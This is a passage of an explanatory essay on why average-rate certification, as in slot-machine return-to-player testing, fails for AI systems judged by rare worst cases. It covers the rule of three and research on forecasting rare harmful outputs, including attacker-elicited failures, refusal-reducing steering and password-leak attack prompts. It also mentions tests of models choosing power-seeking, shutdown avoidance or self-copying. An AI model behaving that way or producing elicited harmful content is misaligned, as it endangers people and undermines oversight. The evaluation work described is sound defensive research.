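# Why average-rate certification fails for systems judged by rare worst cases

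## What does a gaming certificate show, and why is an average enough there?

In gaming certification, a laboratory checks a slot machine or an online casino game against a regulator's rules before the game goes on general release. The best-known figure in certification is the return to player (RTP), the share of all stakes that a game pays back as prizes over a very large number of plays. In the long run, a game with an RTP of 92% keeps 8 pence of every pound staked.

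Developers of AI systems publish averages too, such as the share of test questions a model gets right or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. People also judge these systems by rare, severe failures and by what a determined attacker can make them do, and an average over ordinary use carries little information about either. Gaming is a good comparison because its regulators rely on an average, supplement it with other checks, and work in a setting where it is fairly easy to explain why the average is enough.

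### From submission to certificate

A gaming certificate covers much more than an average. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026), the maker of a new machine develops it, obtains a certificate from a registered independent laboratory, submits the file to the Board, may have to run a field test in a casino, and then receives approval or refusal. The Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) limits an ordinary field test to 180 days, with a possible extension of 90. The maker can skip the test if a comparable jurisdiction has approved the device and at least ten units have been open to the public there for 30 days or more.

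The maker must disclose almost everything about the game. The *Composite Submission Requirements Document* (2020) from Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private test laboratory, requires all the source code, the tools needed to compile it, the sequence of symbols on each reel, and every winning combination with its payout and the number of ways it can occur. The maker must also submit the calculation sheets, known as PAR sheets, from which the theoretical RTP follows. If a player can change the paytable, for instance by betting more credits, GLI requires a separate calculation for each choice. The equipment in the laboratory must be functionally identical to what the maker will ship. Nevada also requires a full description of how the device works, in technical and lay language, which the maker signs under penalty of perjury.

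Reviewers then read the code of the control program, the software that decides a gaming machine's outcomes, payouts and accounts. Nevada's legal definition covers the software that generates random numbers, translates them into symbols, pays wins and authenticates other software. It leaves out graphics and sound unless a player needs them to understand the game. The most concrete account of the review is *Gaming Device Control Programs*, from Ontario's regulator, the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO). The document requires the reviewer to trace the path from the random number to the outcome and confirm that no other routine alters the result or bypasses the draw. The reviewer must also account for every other place where the program calls for a random number, and rule out cheat code and "Easter eggs", features a programmer has hidden in the software. Ontario does not require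 an outside laboratory for this. A maker may authorise its own people if they had no direct part in developing the device.

The July draft of *GLI-19*, GLI's standard for online games, likewise has the laboratory look for malicious code and for "undisclosed switches or parameters" that could influence randomness or fair play (GLI, 2026). Both reviews are searches for a hidden trigger, a condition unknown to the tester under which a system behaves differently. Testers who only played the game might never find such a trigger. Reading the code gives them a real chance of finding it, because a person can follow a control program line by line.

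The calculation of the designed RTP comes next, and a toy game shows how it works. Suppose the game has 100 equally likely outcomes:

| Prize (in stakes) | Outcomes out of 100 | Probability | Contribution to RTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 5 | 9 | 0.09 | 45% |
| 45 | 1 | 0.01 | 45% |

Multiplying each prize by its probability and adding the results gives 0.90 stakes per play, an RTP of 90%, without anyone having to play the game. A real PAR sheet contains the same calculation for millions of combinations and for bonus rounds, and the laboratory checks the arithmetic against the code. Nevada requires the percentage to be "mathematically demonstrable" and at least 75% for every wager the device offers, so a maker cannot offset a wager that returns less than 75% with a more generous one.

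Testers also use play to check the mathematics. The British Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) describes three kinds of play. In simulation, the game plays itself many times, with the number depending on how much its payouts vary, and the tester compares the result with the expected RTP. About an hour of manual play exposes the common prizes and most display errors. Emulation replicates rare outcomes, such as jackpot triggers and maximum prizes, so that testers can see whether the game handles them correctly without waiting for them to occur in a random sample.

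Testers separately check the random number generator (RNG), the hardware or software that produces the numbers deciding each outcome. In GLI's example, the maker of a game that draws five numbers between 1 and 49 must supply a file of 51 million draws, produced the same way as in the live game. Testers usually start with the chi-squared test. For each possible result, they square the difference between the observed and expected counts, divide by the expected count, and add up the terms. A large total means that the results do not follow the intended distribution. Nevada applies this test at 95% confidence. Under the GLI-19 draft, the laboratory chooses a set of tests to suit the game, including tests for dependence between one draw and the next, and judges the set as a whole at 99% confidence.

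These tests can catch faults that an average hides. Suppose a faulty version of the toy game never pays the 45-stake prize and pays the 5-stake prize twice as often, on 18% of plays. Its RTP is still exactly 90%. Over 10,000 plays, it would produce roughly 8,200 losses, 1,800 small prizes and no large ones, where the design predicts 9,000, 900 and 100. The chi-squared statistic would be about 1,071, well above 5.99, the threshold for failing at 95% confidence.

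A generator's output can look perfectly random statistically and still be predictable to someone who knows the algorithm and its starting value. So the GLI-19 draft also requires an RNG that an intelligent attacker with modern computers cannot feasibly break, even with the source code. The attacker must not be able to predict future outputs from past ones or force the generator into a known state by feeding it inputs, and learning its internal state at one moment must give at most a short-lived advantage. Ontario has required cryptographic strength in newly developed control programs since July 2020. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require it of software generators only in devices approved from January 2027. The same standards require a machine to resist forced entry and to have a lockable cover over the circuit boards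 that hold its control programs.

The laboratory's final report covers one identified program. To show that the source code it read is the code that will run, GLI compiles the source itself, or watches the maker do so, and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the maker's file. A hash is a short digital fingerprint used to check that a file is unchanged. The Maine Gambling Control Board's *Criteria for Independent Laboratory Certification* requires every report to include such a fingerprint for every critical control program file. GLI's conclusion about an RNG applies only to the RNG with the recorded fingerprint. If the fingerprint changes, the conclusion lapses until GLI has examined why.

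Under its *Product Certification Scheme*, GLI (2026) either issues a report marked "PASS" for a named set of a jurisdiction's requirements or denies certification, with no grade in between. The scheme tests samples that represent later production and does not monitor products after certification, although customers must report changes at once. Regulators and operators are responsible for any checking in the field. Nevada also notes that its approval of a device does not certify the device's safety.

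### The tolerance band

The designed RTP is a long-run figure, and a finite run of play will rarely match it exactly. To decide whether a measured result is close enough, a tester also needs the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the payout on one play, in units of the stake. For the toy game, the mean of the squared payout is 0.09 × 25 + 0.01 × 2,025 = 22.5. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.81, gives a variance of 21.69, so the volatility is about 4.66. The large prize accounts for 20.25 of the 22.5, so nearly all of the volatility comes from an event that occurs on average once in a hundred plays.

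When n plays are independent and at equal stakes, the standard deviation of their average payout is the volatility σ divided by the square root of n. For large n the average follows a bell curve closely, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. That gives the tolerance band, the range around the designed RTP within which measured results count as chance variation:

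designed RTP ± 1.96 × σ / √n

For the toy game, the band is about ±91 percentage points after 100 plays, ±9.1 after 10,000 and ±0.91 after a million, so making it ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many plays. The bell curve is a poor approximation at 100 plays, but 100 plays are still too few to be useful.

The Gambling Commission's *Live return to player performance monitoring of games of chance* (2021), guidance for operators who monitor payouts after release, gives a more realistic example. A game has a designed RTP of 91.68% and a volatility of 5.6. In a month, players stake £1,200,000 over 400,000 plays and win back £1,085,000, for a measured RTP of 90.42%. The tolerance is 1.96 × 5.6 / √400,000, or ±1.735 percentage points, so the acceptable range is 89.94% to 93.42%. (The Commission rounds the tolerance to 1.75 and gives 89.93% to 93.43%.) The measured RTP is 1.26 points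 below the designed RTP but within this range, so the game passes.

A pass of this kind means that the data are compatible with the designed return of 91.68%, but it does not prove that the game returns that much. A game with a true RTP of 90.5% could easily have produced the same month's results. If the true figure lay exactly at the lower edge of the band, a measurement on 400,000 plays would flag the game only about half the time. More plays make the test stricter. At 800,000 plays the Commission's tolerance is ±1.23 points, and the same 90.42% would fall just outside it. A sound game will also fail a 95% test about once in 20 measurements, so the Commission treats one failure as a reason to look further and repeated failures as possible evidence of a fault. Operators may widen the band to 99% confidence but no further, since a very wide band would let real faults through.

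The formula also assumes that every play carries the same stake. Suppose half the plays in the Commission's example were at £1 and half at £5, which gives the same turnover. The large bets would dominate the total, and the correct band would be about 20% wider, near ±2.09 points. The Commission recognises this and suggests measuring each main stake level separately, which can also reveal a fault that exists at only one level.

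### Four conditions that make an average sufficient

An average is the right thing to certify in gaming because each loss is small and capped, the distribution of outcomes is known by design, plays are independent, and nobody can steer the outcome.

On one play of the toy game, the player can lose one stake and the casino can lose 44, and both know this beforehand. With losses of that size, repeated many times, the casino cares about the total, which the average determines. Over a million plays at one stake each, it expects to keep 100,000 stakes, give or take about 9,100, and no single play can ruin that result. These limits apply only to each play, so a person can still lose a great deal in an evening on a machine with an excellent RTP. Regulators deal with that harm through other rules, such as the British requirements for responsible gambling facilities.

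The calculation sheet matters because it supplies the volatility as well as the mean. Without it, a tester would have to estimate both from play, for example from 100 plays of the toy game. In about 37% of such trials, the 45-stake prize never appears. The tester would then typically measure an RTP near 45% and a volatility near 1.4, and would compute a band from about 17% to 74%, well below the true value of 90%. With the designed volatility of 4.66, the same tester would know that 100 plays leave an uncertainty of ±91 points and would draw no conclusion. Gaming testers use samples to confirm a distribution that is already written down, which is much easier than discovering one.

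The formula contains the square root of n because the plays are independent. The GLI-19 draft requires that knowledge of one draw give no information about later draws, and Ontario forbids bet size or play history from influencing the random source. Nevada and Ontario also forbid a machine from changing any of its functions based on the share of stakes it has actually kept, so it cannot reduce its payout rate after a large payout. Small departures from independence would make the band much wider. If every pair of plays in the Commission's example had a correlation of only 0.001, perhaps because a shared fault pushed them all in the same direction, the band after 400,000 plays would be about ±35 points instead of ±1.74, and further play would hardly narrow it.

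Finally, a slot player presses a button and cannot influence the outcome. The average over ordinary players is therefore also the average for the most determined player, as long as the RNG and the cabinet are secure, though cheats have sometimes defeated both. Where players do have influence, regulators do not treat the RTP as one fixed number. For a game with an element of skill, GLI asks the maker what playing strategy the calculation assumes. For virtual sports, where the return depends on which bets people choose, the Gambling Commission recommends comparing how often each outcome occurs with its designed probability.

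Progressive jackpots, which grow as people play, are a difficult case even in gaming. The Commission accepts that measuring the RTP of jackpots "might not be feasible", because they are infrequent and very large. For example, a jackpot of one million stakes with a probability of 1 in 20 million adds 5 points to a game's RTP and has a volatility of about 224. Narrowing the tolerance on those 5 points to ±1 would take about 1.9 billion plays. The Commission advises measuring the base game without the jackpot and checking instead whether the frequency, distribution and average size of jackpots are as expected. This works because the expected values are specified in the game's design. A jackpot is a tail event, an outcome far rarer and more severe than the typical one (severe, here, for whoever pays it). Even with a complete specification, the regulator does not rely on the average return to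 test it.

AI systems can break all four conditions. The harm from one output may have no limit comparable to a stake, especially when the system can act on other computers or help someone build a weapon. A language model has no calculation sheet because its behaviour comes from training, so testers have to estimate it from samples. Thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws, so their errors tend to occur together. Users write the inputs, so a hostile user can search for ones that cause failures. How far each condition fails depends on the use. An average error rate describes a model that sorts photographs or filters advertising well, because its errors do little harm and its stream of inputs is fairly steady.

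### Three measures of failure

Once the conditions fail, we need to say which quantity a test has measured. Let x be an input to a system and h(x) the resulting harm, on whatever scale the tester has chosen. In the simplest case, h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The expected rate is how often, or how badly, a system fails on average over a stated distribution of inputs. Writing D for the distribution, it is the mean of the harm:

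R(D) = E[h(x)], with x drawn from D

RTP belongs to this family. If harm is the player's net loss, measured in stakes, the toy game has R = 0.10, which is 1 minus the RTP. R is meaningful only together with D, because the same system can have a different rate on a different mix of inputs.

A worst-case bound is a limit on harm that holds for every input in a stated set. Writing S for the set, the quantity in question is the maximum:

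W(S) = max h(x), over all x in S

A bound is a number b together with a demonstration that W(S) ≤ b. It does not depend on how likely each input is. In the toy game, if S is all 100 outcomes, the player's bound is one stake, which follows from the rules without any testing.

The elicited rate is how often a system fails when someone with a stated budget tries to make it fail. The attacker budget, B, covers the time, attempts, money, skill and access allowed to whoever is trying to cause a failure. Within it the attacker chooses inputs x₁ to xₖ, and the outcome of the attack is the worst result found:

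M(B) = max {h(x₁), …, h(xₖ)}

If failures are scored as 1 and everything else as 0, the elicited rate is the average of M(B) over repeated attacks, which is the share of attacks that succeed. If all the attacker's inputs lie in S, M(B) cannot exceed W(S). A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on W(S), while a proof gives an upper bound. After an unsuccessful attack, it is still possible that a larger budget would have found a failure.

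The three can differ widely even for a system with a single flaw. Suppose a system accepts a million different inputs, all equally common in ordinary use, and fails completely on exactly one. Its expected failure rate is one in a million, but its maximum over the full set is 1. An attacker who can try 1,000 different inputs without knowing where to look will succeed in 0.1% of attacks. If a clue narrows the search to 1,000 candidates, the same attacker will succeed every time.

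## How much can clean tests say about rare failures?

Two systems can have the same expected rate of harm and still deserve different treatment from a regulator. Suppose that a parcel sorter fails once in 100 uses, each time damaging a parcel worth £100, and that a valve controller in a chemical plant fails once in a million uses, each time causing an accident that costs £1 million. Each system's failures cost £1 per use on average. Over 10,000 uses, the sorter will damage about 100 parcels, give or take 20. The controller will probably run without a fault, but there is a 1% chance of a £1 million accident.

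A regulator may accept the sorter and refuse the controller because one large loss can be worse than many small losses with the same total. A company can pay for 10,000 damaged parcels out of revenue as the damage occurs, but the same sum due in one day may bankrupt it, and no payment reverses a death. In principle, the regulator could include bankruptcy and irreversible harm in the cost scale. If the figure of 10,000 already included them, the two systems would be equally bad, and it would be inconsistent to refuse only the controller on these grounds.

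Even then, the regulator would have much better evidence about the sorter. Suppose that both machines are ten times worse than their makers believe. In a test of 10,000 uses, the sorter damages about 1,000 parcels instead of 100, an obvious discrepancy. The controller now fails once in 100,000 uses, so it still has about a 90% chance of finishing the test without a failure. If it does, its test record is the same as a perfect machine's, even though its expected harm is ten times what the maker claimed. Engineers can also learn from the sorter's failures because each one does little harm, whereas the controller's first failure is the accident that the regulator wanted to prevent.

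### The rule of three

A short calculation shows how much a clean record does establish. If a system fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

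p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.0003, which still allows an average of up to 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. After a million clean tests, it allows up to 30. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

The 3/n limit means that a system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in at least 95% of such test runs. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. It also doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, since that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test.

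The tolerance band from gaming certification does not help here. If 10,000 results all show zero harm, their measured volatility is zero, so the band would have no width.

Passing is also hard for good systems. To show that the valve controller fails at most once in a million uses, the tester needs about 3 million clean tests. A controller that fails exactly once in a million uses would get through all of them only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to fail only about once in 58 million uses, far less often than the rule allows.

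The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of inputs as real use. If the tests are 10,000 rewordings of 100 requests, they may carry much less information than 10,000 separate requests. If they are all cookery questions, even 10,000 clean answers don't limit how often the model could fail on questions about poisons.

### The limits of reliability testing

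Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, excluding software faults. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that one system meets the requirement takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

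Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

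Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating from faults they had already repaired. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the required level, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system that handles ten inputs a second. The line reached that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

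They allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in use and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect one failure in about 1.3 years of testing. Language models partly fit this description, since developers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for real users. But language models also receive an enormous number of queries in use. If a developer runs a million clean tests and users then send 10 billion queries, the upper bound from the rule of three is still 30,000 failures.

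Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other side and asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. On their model, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the system therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Any greater confidence has to come from prior evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that enough existed. Suppose a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next product will also succeed is 11/12, or 92%, which is of little use when the requirement is one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought combining such a record with a long clean test would help, but not dramatically.

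The safety margins of mechanical engineering do not carry over to software. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will hold the expected load. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, and often has no quantity like load that an engineer can increase. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

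The best-known modern version of the argument is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars. It applies the formula behind the rule of three. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would almost certainly fail the test.

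Testing takes more miles once deaths occur. If the cars have the same death rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. If they are 20% safer, it takes about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer at all. More common harms are much easier to test. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury is enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash is enough for the crash rate.

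These figures assume that the car and the roads stay the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the RAND study dated and pointed out that any software update or change in operating conditions may invalidate earlier miles. He added that the human baseline varies widely and is hard to determine. These problems make it even harder to establish safety by driving.

### Forecasting from near misses

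A tester can learn more from a clean test than that it had zero failures if they can measure how close each case came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

They started with the failure probability of each query. A language model usually chooses its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same query can lead to a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. A query with a failure probability of 0.001 will probably look safe if the tester asks it once. (Jones and colleagues call this the "elicitation probability", but it belongs to one fixed query, whereas an elicited rate depends on an attacker who chooses queries.)

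The next step converts each failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. The tester then ranks the scores. Among 1,000 test queries, the highest score represents roughly the one-in-1,000 query, the second highest represents the one-in-500 query, and so on.

To go beyond the sample, Jones and colleagues turned to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three forms. They assumed the form named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then high in the tail

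ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. They found a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing the first formula turns it back into a probability.

A made-up example shows the effect. On this line, the logarithm of the failure probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the test gives 10⁻⁸ for the one-in-100 query and 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-1,000 query. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, and the forecast continues the pattern:

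| Rarity of the query | Failure probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵, about 3 in 100,000 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴, about 4 in 10,000 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻²·⁵, about 3 in 1,000 | forecast |

A developer also wants to know the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment. If query i has failure probability pᵢ, that chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all queries. It can be high even if no single query is likely to fail. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

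Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models. To save computation, they defined "failure" in most of these tests as producing one particular harmful sentence, whose probability they could calculate directly.

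The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, though 72% came within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within one order of magnitude.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which mostly reflect ordinary queries, and extrapolated from its mean and standard deviation. That method missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores. The gap was wider when they forecast the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a set threshold, with the line missing by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the bell curve by between 3.3 and 4.0.

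A smaller experiment used a more realistic definition of failure. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained a key piece of information. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but with so few answers per query, the experiment could detect only fairly large failure probabilities, which left less room for large errors. In 75% of cases, the forecast correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

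They also tested behaviour that no one was trying to provoke. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under system prompts that gave it a role such as medical or sales assistant. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the bell curve. When no prompt in the test sample had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the error was 0.14, against 0.18.

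These forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a million-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expected the method to extend to such scales but could not check this. In another experiment in the same paper, the forecasts were slightly too high, and the excess grew with longer extrapolations.

### Estimating rare outputs directly

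The forecast needs a failure probability for every test query, and measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a test with one answer per query can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round refusals. For each request, they first took the one answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 random answers from each model.

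| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Few people will ask the same question 10,000 times, but a large population of users may do so between them.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples per request, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. The tester draws answers from a different model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the real model and one in ten under the substitute. It will appear about 100 times in 1,000 samples from the substitute. Each appearance counts as 1/100,000, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the average over the 1,000 samples is about one in a million,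 which matches the real model's probability.

The substitute has to produce the same kinds of harmful answers as the real model, or the estimate becomes very noisy. Angell and colleagues made one by "steering" the real model, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, to make it less likely to refuse. They then searched for the settings that gave the least noisy estimates. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 clean samples from the real model would show only that the failure rate is below 0.6%. The method needs access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge that can misclassify answers.

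Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied randomness in the inputs instead. Their models always gave the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and they asked how often a random input would make a model output a particular rare token. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters. For each combination of model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

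Two of the methods used importance sampling, with a search that favoured inputs likely to produce the token. Another used only ordinary inputs. It recorded the model's final internal state on each input, split each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the recombination method, and both beat plain sampling.

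Wu and Hilton thought methods that do not search for inputs that cause a failure could still be useful. Their example was a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No feasible search will find an input that gives one chosen hash, but the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A rare failure in a language model could be equally hard to find. They also acknowledged that real harms involve long answers or sequences of actions, not single tokens.

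Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both the search and recombination methods. For the rarest tokens, searches often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by fitting a correction to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because the two parts of a state can be uncorrelated without being independent.

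Their alternative breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be split into six stages, with one case in ten surviving each stage. The method starts from a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of the survivors, and repeats. It then multiplies the survival rates to get the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate.

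Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) argue in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that, at least for forecasts of the kind Jones and colleagues make, an overestimate is not a reliable safety margin if its size depends on the model and the test. They would rather make the forecast accurate and then add an explicit margin. Someone certifying against catastrophe might prefer a method that overestimates, but an accurate forecast with an explicit margin seems better for a certificate because readers could see how much caution it contains.

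### Does deployment bring more queries of the same kind?

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. The forecast can fail even if that is true. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment of 10 billion will include about 100. If the other prompts carry no information about these rare ones, no method that uses only the test results can predict them.

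The rule of three applies to kinds of queries as well as to failures. A kind of query that is absent from 1,000 randomly chosen test queries may still make up 0.3% of traffic, or 30,000 queries in 10 million. The extreme-value forecast can predict less harm than that only on the assumption that the unseen queries continue the pattern of the worst ones in the sample.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They took user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Their forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude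 too low. Jones and colleagues had found such forecasts too low only about a third of the time, but a single model had written all their queries for each substance from a single instruction. Real users' prompts are more varied, which may explain much of the difference.

The same paper separates the forecast error into parts. One part is noise from the particular test sample, which tends to push the forecast up with the standard fit to ten points. A second part appears when the tail is curved instead of straight, and it can push the forecast either way. A third part pushes the forecast down when the test sample lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query found in deployment. Fitting more points or using a better formula can reduce some of the error, but neither can supply the missing queries.

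Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, used the first to forecast the worst failures in the second, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. The model could become more predictable by getting worse, so their main version blocked adjustments that would directly raise a query's risk score.

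In one experiment, a small language model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Especially effective attack prompts made up 0.32% of the queries, so a test sample of 44 had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of less than 6.

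The advantage was smaller in a simulated maze with rare layouts full of traps. There the new training reduced the error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. Adding a correction to the forecast raised these factors to 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of the new training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 held-out sets.

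Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version in none.

The assumption fails more seriously when the mix of queries changes. Even small changes in wording can greatly affect the risk of failure. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's failure probability rose from 0.0002 to 0.45 with the most harmful rewording. They then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other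 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both parts. The result therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests much more than it supports forecasts about new requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested a larger change by drawing the test sample only from the mildest family of password attacks and the deployment set from the other families. The untrained model's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that, in a large enough deployment, two query distributions that are almost identical by standard measures of distance can differ by any amount in their worst cases. So a developer who finds that ordinary traffic closely resembles the test set has learned little about the worst cases.

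Training with examples from the new families reduced the error about as much as before. A developer can collect such examples when use changes gradually, but not in advance when an attacker invents new prompts in response to the model's refusals.

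## How were certified games beaten and rigged?

Players have beaten certified games by exploiting flaws in machines that ran exactly the software a laboratory had approved, and insiders have rigged games by secretly changing the software. Most of these attacks relied on behaviour that ordinary play almost never produced, so the certified averages stayed roughly right for everyone else.

### The Game King bug

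Game King is a video poker machine made by International Game Technology (IGT). The player bets, receives five cards, keeps some and replaces the rest, and the final hand determines the prize. In September 2002 IGT released a version that let players switch between many poker games and several bet levels on one machine. One program in the release, G0001640, passed laboratory testing and source code review even though it contained a series of subtle errors.

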